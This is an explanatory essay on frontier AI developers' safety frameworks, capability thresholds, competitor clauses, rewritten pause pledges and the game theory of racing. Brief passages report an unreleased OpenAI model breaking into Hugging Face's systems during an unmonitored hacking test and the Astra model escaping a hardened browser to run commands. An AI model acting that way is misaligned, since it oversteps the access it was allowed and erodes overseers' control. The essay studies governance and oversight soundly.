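# Collective action and outside pressure when AI developers race past their own safety limits

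## Frontier AI developers and the limits they set themselves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. As of December 2026, three companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them in the United States. Competitors abroad include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in China, and Mistral in France.

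The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the frontier moves as models improve, and a system that qualified in 2023 would be unremarkable now. Frontier models are also general-purpose. A company trains a single model on an enormous body of text and code, rather than one model for biology and another for hacking. The skill that helps a student plan an experiment may also help someone else grow a pathogen, and the company often learns how much help the model can give only once training is well under way.

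Developers have responded to that uncertainty with safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such documents as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling the most advanced models before and during deployment, meaning their release for use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers that recurred most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The policies are concerned with very large harms. OpenAI, for instance, counts a harm as severe if it kills or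 gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### How a threshold works

Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its original policy as an "if-then" commitment. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must put stricter protections in place. The level of ability that triggers this duty is called a capability threshold. One example is the ability to help with biological weapons, which eleven of the twelve frameworks METR compared cover in some form.

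A company first has to define how much help from a model is too much. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI set its "High" threshold at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Its next threshold, "Critical", is a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could use connected equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. These definitions need a baseline because libraries and search engines also give a would-be attacker some help. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, used search engines and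 textbooks.

The next step is testing, and the cheapest tests are question sets such as LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Uplift trials, which cost more, have novices attempt part of the work with the model's help so that evaluators can estimate how much further it takes them. METR notes that Anthropic used both methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and also checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen. Tests can underestimate a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions, because a little more training could bring out knowledge that its score doesn't reflect. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore counted anything a model could do after extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

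Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold takes judgement as well as test scores, and the judgement can be hard. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give a novice the prohibited degree of help. But the model did so much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Anthropic, in a report on its safeguards, said it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard. The company switched the protections on as a precaution. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the worry that the model might help a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, make a far more destructive weapon.

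By February 2026 the tests had become even less informative. Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

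Once the company decides that a model has reached the threshold, or may have, it must apply the matching safeguards. Some of these protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its restrictions. Other safeguards limit what users can get from the model. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran automatic filters over what users typed and what the model answered. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company aimed these measures narrowly at extended, start-to-finish help with a weapons project and left ordinary biology alone. Anthropic later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. Higher thresholds require much stronger protection. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers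 is "currently not possible".

If the safeguards are missing, the last step is to halt deployment or to halt development, which means stopping training. Frameworks include halts in development because a model can do damage before it is released. Someone could steal the weights, or the model could escape control while staff are using it internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical threshold it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Meta committed in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

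A developer breaches its own framework when it continues past a threshold without the safeguards the framework requires there, not when it merely reaches the threshold. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 is an example of a framework working as intended.

### From one company's promise to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023. It had developed the idea with ARC Evals, which later became METR, and modelled the structure on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 covered systems such as a chess program or a 2018 language model and required no special precautions. Anthropic placed its own models at the time at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. The company acknowledged that it was still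 designing the system while using it, and promised to define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model.

In the document's central promise, Anthropic committed to stop scaling or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The company used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more computing power or better methods. Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement to the British government that autumn.

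In a footnote to the same policy, Anthropic said it might lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means. It ruled out doing so because of other companies' language models, even if a competitor's model already posed the same catastrophic risk. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic hoped its policy would lead developers to compete on safety, with competitors copying it and governments eventually drawing on it for laws. This happened to a fair extent. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The British government was preparing the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and asked companies to publish their policies beforehand. Its list of emerging practices included setting risk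 thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, and preparing to pause if those safeguards were not in place. The government stressed that it was not mandating any of these practices.

At the next summit, most of the industry made, at least on paper, the promise that one company had made in 2023. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. The companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model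 or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The pledge was voluntary, and the signatories noted that their approaches might evolve with the science. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported the pledge alongside a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The researchers contrasted AI with medicines, where a regulator decides whether a product reaches the market, and argued that testing models is "meaningless" unless somebody can block a dangerous one.

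Four more companies later joined, bringing the total to twenty signatories. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not yet published anything, including Mistral and Zhipu. The proportion with frameworks is similar among the leading developers alone. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. Five had frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four did not (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral).

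### Who writes, judges and amends the rule

The company that builds the model also writes the rule for it, decides whether it has kept the rule, and can change it.

Each developer drafts its own thresholds, so frameworks that look alike can set quite different standards. xAI's framework concerns events that could kill more than a hundred people or cost over $1 billion, while OpenAI's figures are in the thousands of people and the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind refers to severe harm without describing it in detail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can justify its own pace of release while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its competitors. In 2023 the British government had asked for tests specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on the result,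 but it conceded in the same document that the science was probably too young to provide a reliable set of them.

The companies also judge their own compliance. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Companies sometimes reach verdicts that go against their own interests. Anthropic accepted the stricter standard for Claude Opus 4 without proof that it applied, and OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed any model at that level. Still, outsiders learn of such verdicts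 because the company chooses to announce them, and they seldom have the evidence to check a verdict in the company's favour.

Every framework in METR's comparison includes provisions for revising it. This is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 could have specified the right protections for the models of 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's policy after the first. But a company can also revise its framework to loosen a limit that its models are about to reach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, just as Astra neared the Critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what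 competitors do.

Legislators have begun to build on the frameworks while still leaving companies to write them. California now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends leaving the design to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The paper argues that AI changes so fast that governments may entrench the wrong rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. This approach makes a published promise harder for a company to ignore, but does much less to stop it from publishing a weaker one.

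A self-imposed limit is easy to keep while the threshold is far away. It gets harder when a model is close to the threshold, the safeguards are unfinished and a rival looks ready to go ahead, because a company that stops alone may simply fall behind. Suppose several developers say publicly that they have passed their thresholds, or dropped the promises attached to them, and are continuing because the others have not stopped. Such statements could lead companies to abandon their safety frameworks altogether, by confirming to each that nobody else will hold back. They could also give voters, employees, courts and governments a reason to impose from outside the limits that the companies could not keep by themselves. What determines which of these happens?

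## What counts as breaching a threshold

People who say an AI company has crossed its own red line may mean any of five acts, only two of which break the company's rule.

| What the company does | Has it kept its own rule? | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a threshold with the required safeguards in place | Yes | Whatever the company announces |
| Goes past a threshold without the required safeguards, and admits it | No | That the company has broken its word |
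| Invokes a competitor clause | Yes, because the rule contains the exception | Depends on whether the clause obliges the company to speak up |
| Rewrites the rule before a model gets there | Yes, as far as the new rule goes | The new text, and sometimes the reasons |
| Goes past a threshold without the required safeguards, and keeps quiet | No | Nothing, until a leak, an audit or a late disclosure |

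As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have admitted a breach in the strict sense. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced that they reached thresholds, and both began changing their rules in the same year. Anthropic has also disclosed that one of its safeguards was off for eleven months.

A company that knows it will reach a threshold before its safeguards are ready can use an exception or change the rule. Either would hurt the company far less than stopping or openly breaking its word.

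### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The company's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help with the defence.

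Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. A footnote now covered any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, but it said it would also invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

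OpenAI added more conditions to its own clause, in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it adjusts the safeguards it requires in that area. It must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
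- publicly acknowledge that it is making the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

If two companies had the same clause, the last condition would stop either from letting its safeguards drop below the other's. It would do very little to restrain a company whose rival has no safeguards. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, except for the public acknowledgement, which anyone can check.

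OpenAI also takes competitors into account when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are good enough. One factor the group weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have passed the same threshold. OpenAI's duty of public acknowledgement does not cover this judgement, although the company promises in general to publish its reasons for major releases.

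Google DeepMind's equivalent is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommends some protections for the whole industry, because they benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. It says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same. It sets no test for confirming what a rival has done, and does not promise to announce when it is holding back a safeguard for this reason.

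### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, builds the exception into the structure of the whole document. Each capability threshold now has two lists of protections. The first is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

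The gap between the lists depends on the threshold. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing Level 3 protections whatever its rivals do, and it expects to meet the industry-wide standard too. The gap is much wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which is designed to stop state-level hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep complete logs of critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, toughen internal testing of its safeguards, and report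 publicly on all of this.

Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the policy contains the promises that still depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where most developers are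 careful and one is not. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and here it promises only to make a significant effort to match a rival's better protections when it could adopt them as easily as the rival did.

The pledge to lobby the US government also changed. The old footnote promised significant investment in lobbying, but Anthropic now has a duty to report on it. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own contribution is small, it must compare its protections with its competitors' and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If that defence plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both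 approve the report.

The critics' main complaint was that version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first. They thought a company that broke such a promise would face public scrutiny, and possibly regulators. They didn't expect the same reaction if a company called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified a release. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments and cite Anthropic as the excuse. And they thought Anthropic had let people believe the old pledge was firmer than the footnote made it.

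Williams and Freund came round to a more favourable view, largely because of the old policy's incentives. Declaring a threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive measures or a halt, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. If it had kept the pledge and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not that was true. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, and had already doubted that it would ever pause. Still, they pointed out that Anthropic now sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that if only collective action can solve the problem, it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

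Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 April it clarified that it might consider pausing even where the appendix did not require it to, and on 29 April it authorized the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

The revision of 26 May shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has loosened a rule. Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In February, the threshold was a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team with moderate resources. By the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model had to be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, which sounds harder to reach. But the weapon now had to threaten only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic's stated aim was to describe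 the danger more accurately, and the texts alone don't show whether the threshold became harder or easier to reach overall.

### A threshold met by expectation

Only the automated-research threshold has tested the new policy. Anthropic worries that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. In February, its working definition of the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

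By July there were two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend would bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

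Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding condition than it may sound. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means gaining 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

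Anthropic last changed this definition on 8 July, specifying that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stayed steady. The cut-off date for the models covered in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was a week later.

In the report's public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

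METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, and that METR thought the public version had understated the speed-up. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. No measurement in this field is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so the public wording mattered more than the number. A reader told "not yet" would assume a comfortable margin that did not exist.

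METR had been harsher about the previous report. In a May review, METR (2026) thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

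Alongside its November review, METR released a broader study based on internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

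The study does not quite settle whether the policy's threshold has been met. METR compared the present with a recent period, while Anthropic's definition requires a comparison with progress made with little help from AI. The lower end of METR's range is also well short of a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

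Anthropic then settled the matter itself in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Zinner followed the wording through successive drafts. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the system card for its new Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

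The two statements are compatible, because the system card is about one existing model and the prospectus is about how fast Anthropic expects its models to improve. It also makes sense to count expectations, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

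On the evidence so far, Anthropic has reached a threshold but has not breached its framework. Its current policy commits it to the research, logging, testing and reporting in its own plan, and allows it to continue without the much stronger protections on the industry-wide list. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". Before February, it would probably have had to do more. The older policy set a lower research threshold, which a model reached if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had promised that at that point it would produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, but it has since withdrawn that promise. The new policy may have made Anthropic more willing to declare the threshold met, as the policy's defenders hoped, but the declaration now commits the company to less.

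Anthropic could still breach the policy here. If it gained clear evidence that no rival would soon match its next models, the policy's appendix would require it to delay them until it could make a strong case that they were safe.

### Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's Astra raises a different problem, because the April 2025 framework requires that once a model is Critical, OpenAI "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

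In early August, OpenAI explained that a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, the company said that it could not rule out this level for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it was sure that Astra had reached it. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also discovered two unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones.

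When OpenAI announced that verdict, it also said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities and set up monitoring to stop unauthorised actions by the model itself. By the company's account, Astra reached the threshold with the required safeguards in place.

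The 25 days in between are hard to judge, because OpenAI paused some of Astra's training but continued other work under stricter controls. If the instruction to halt applies only once OpenAI has judged a model Critical, the company complied, because it announced the judgement and the finished safeguards together. If the instruction applies as soon as OpenAI can't rule out that level, the work that continued in August looks like a narrow breach.

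The framework's wording supports OpenAI's reading. It calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI did apply these. Anthropic was more cautious in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold and so treated the model as if it had. OpenAI's reading gives a developer some control over when its strictest rule takes effect, since the developer decides when it has enough evidence to conclude that a model has reached the threshold.

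OpenAI was also changing the framework during those weeks. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", and called for an approach that "extends beyond" the existing one. Constantin reported that OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

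Rewriting a safety framework just as a model nears a threshold invites suspicion, though some of the evidence in OpenAI's case counts against it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not cite its competitors or invoke its competitor clause. It also described stricter measures than before, with new monitoring of the most capable models that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. The fair test of any rewrite is to compare what the company must do at the same level of capability before and after it. For OpenAI, the main question is whether the new text keeps the instruction to halt, and in what form.

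### Safeguards nobody knew were missing

Anthropic came closest to admitting a breach in a disclosure unrelated to competition. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's filters against help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in its contractors' conversations with its models, which included 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had failed to notice the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the disclosure. The company revised its February assessment of the danger for the worse, but still rated the risk no higher than "low".

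These filters are among the protections Anthropic adopted when it activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Leaving them off did not necessarily break the policy, because since October 2024 Anthropic had allowed itself to use access controls and monitoring instead of the usual safeguards for internal work and for sufficiently trusted users. If the contractors qualified and those other controls were working, the company complied with the policy. Otherwise, it was in breach for most of a year without knowing it.

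OpenAI had a comparable lapse in the incident that helped prompt its rewrite. During a hacking test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework requires protections against a misbehaving model when OpenAI uses a system with High-level hacking ability internally on a large scale, but a test run may not count as such use.

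Neither company chose to match a rival by going on without a safeguard, so these cases are poor examples of a race. They do show that a developer can be in breach without knowing it, and so be unable to admit it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming but came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about them all. His better opinion depended on Anthropic not leaving out the worst, which readers of a public report cannot check for themselves.

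## Why developers race when each would rather all slowed down

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it blamed a collective action problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard.

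Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has two standard answers. Developers may race because each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Or they may race only because they don't trust one another to stop. The first problem calls for penalties, but reassurance might be enough to solve the second.

### Two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race past a threshold or hold back. The table shows what one of them gets from each outcome, where a higher number is better.

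| Outcome for the developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gains each developer one point whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when both would have got 3 by holding back. Knowing more about the rival's plans wouldn't help, because the best choice is the same either way. Only an expected penalty above 1 point would change it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if the regulator catches one offender in four, a fine worth 3 points has an expected penalty of only 0.75, which is too low to deter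 racing.

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Similarly, a developer here does best when both hold back and worst when it holds back alone. Suppose holding back is worth 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it races. If the rival holds back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back pays better only when p is above two-thirds. Two developers who would both rather stop could therefore keep racing indefinitely because each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back.

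A small penalty can be useful in this game. If racing carries a half-point penalty, the confidence a developer needs to slow down falls from two-thirds to one-half. The same penalty would not change what developers do in the prisoner's dilemma.

Trust gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose that restraint is worth 4 if every developer holds back, and 0 if even one of them races. If a developer has three rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all three do is 73%, which is above the two-thirds needed to make restraint worthwhile. With four rivals the chance falls to 66%, just below that threshold, and with five it is 59%. An agreement that would have worked among four developers can therefore fail among five, even if the newcomer is as reliable as the others. This assumes that the rivals decide independently. If companies that watch one another tend to move together,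 the chance that all of them hold back is higher.

### How much safety a race costs

Developers have options between racing at full speed and stopping, such as going ahead with fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far they would cut those precautions.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

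In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on what they call enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The maximum capability a team can have determines how much it can gain by skipping precautions. If that maximum is high, the teams differ so much in skill that dropping a few precautions seldom changes which team wins. If it is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so all the teams end up taking none.

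Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams at enmity 1, with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either one's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has little reason to reduce its precautions. Lowering its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, and the two effects cancel out. Once capabilities are public, the teams know how close the race is. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, the second team could overtake it by dropping precautions, so the leader reduces its own until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. At enmity 1,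 the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least 1.

More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risk rises from zero to 60% when no team knows its own or others' capabilities. Halving the enmity between teams lowers that to 20%. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

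Nobody has measured the enmity between real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The finding that information can be dangerous also applies only to knowledge of how close the runner-up is. In the model, a team can't learn that a rival has stopped and respond by stopping too. When a real developer announces that it has passed a threshold and is carrying on, its rivals learn about both its capability and its conduct.

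### Shared disasters in the laboratory

Economists have run experiments, mostly with climate change in mind, to test whether fear of a common disaster is enough to make people cooperate. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes one in which students were put into groups of six and given €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group raised €120, half of its money, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost what they had left with a probability they knew in advance.

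When that probability was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, only one of ten did, and at 10% none did. The failures at 10% made sense, since a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for one who paid a fair share. At 90%, students in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, yet half of the groups still missed the target.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested which kind of uncertainty undermines cooperation. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual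 contribution, but neither was binding.

In the other versions, the students didn't know the loss (anywhere from €10 to €20), the threshold (anywhere from 100 to 200 chips), or both. A spinning wheel settled these numbers after everyone had bought their chips.

Groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss in 18 of 20 cases. The other two failed because a single student in the group bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, and all ten groups in that version succeeded. But cooperation collapsed when students didn't know the threshold. Sixteen of 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost.

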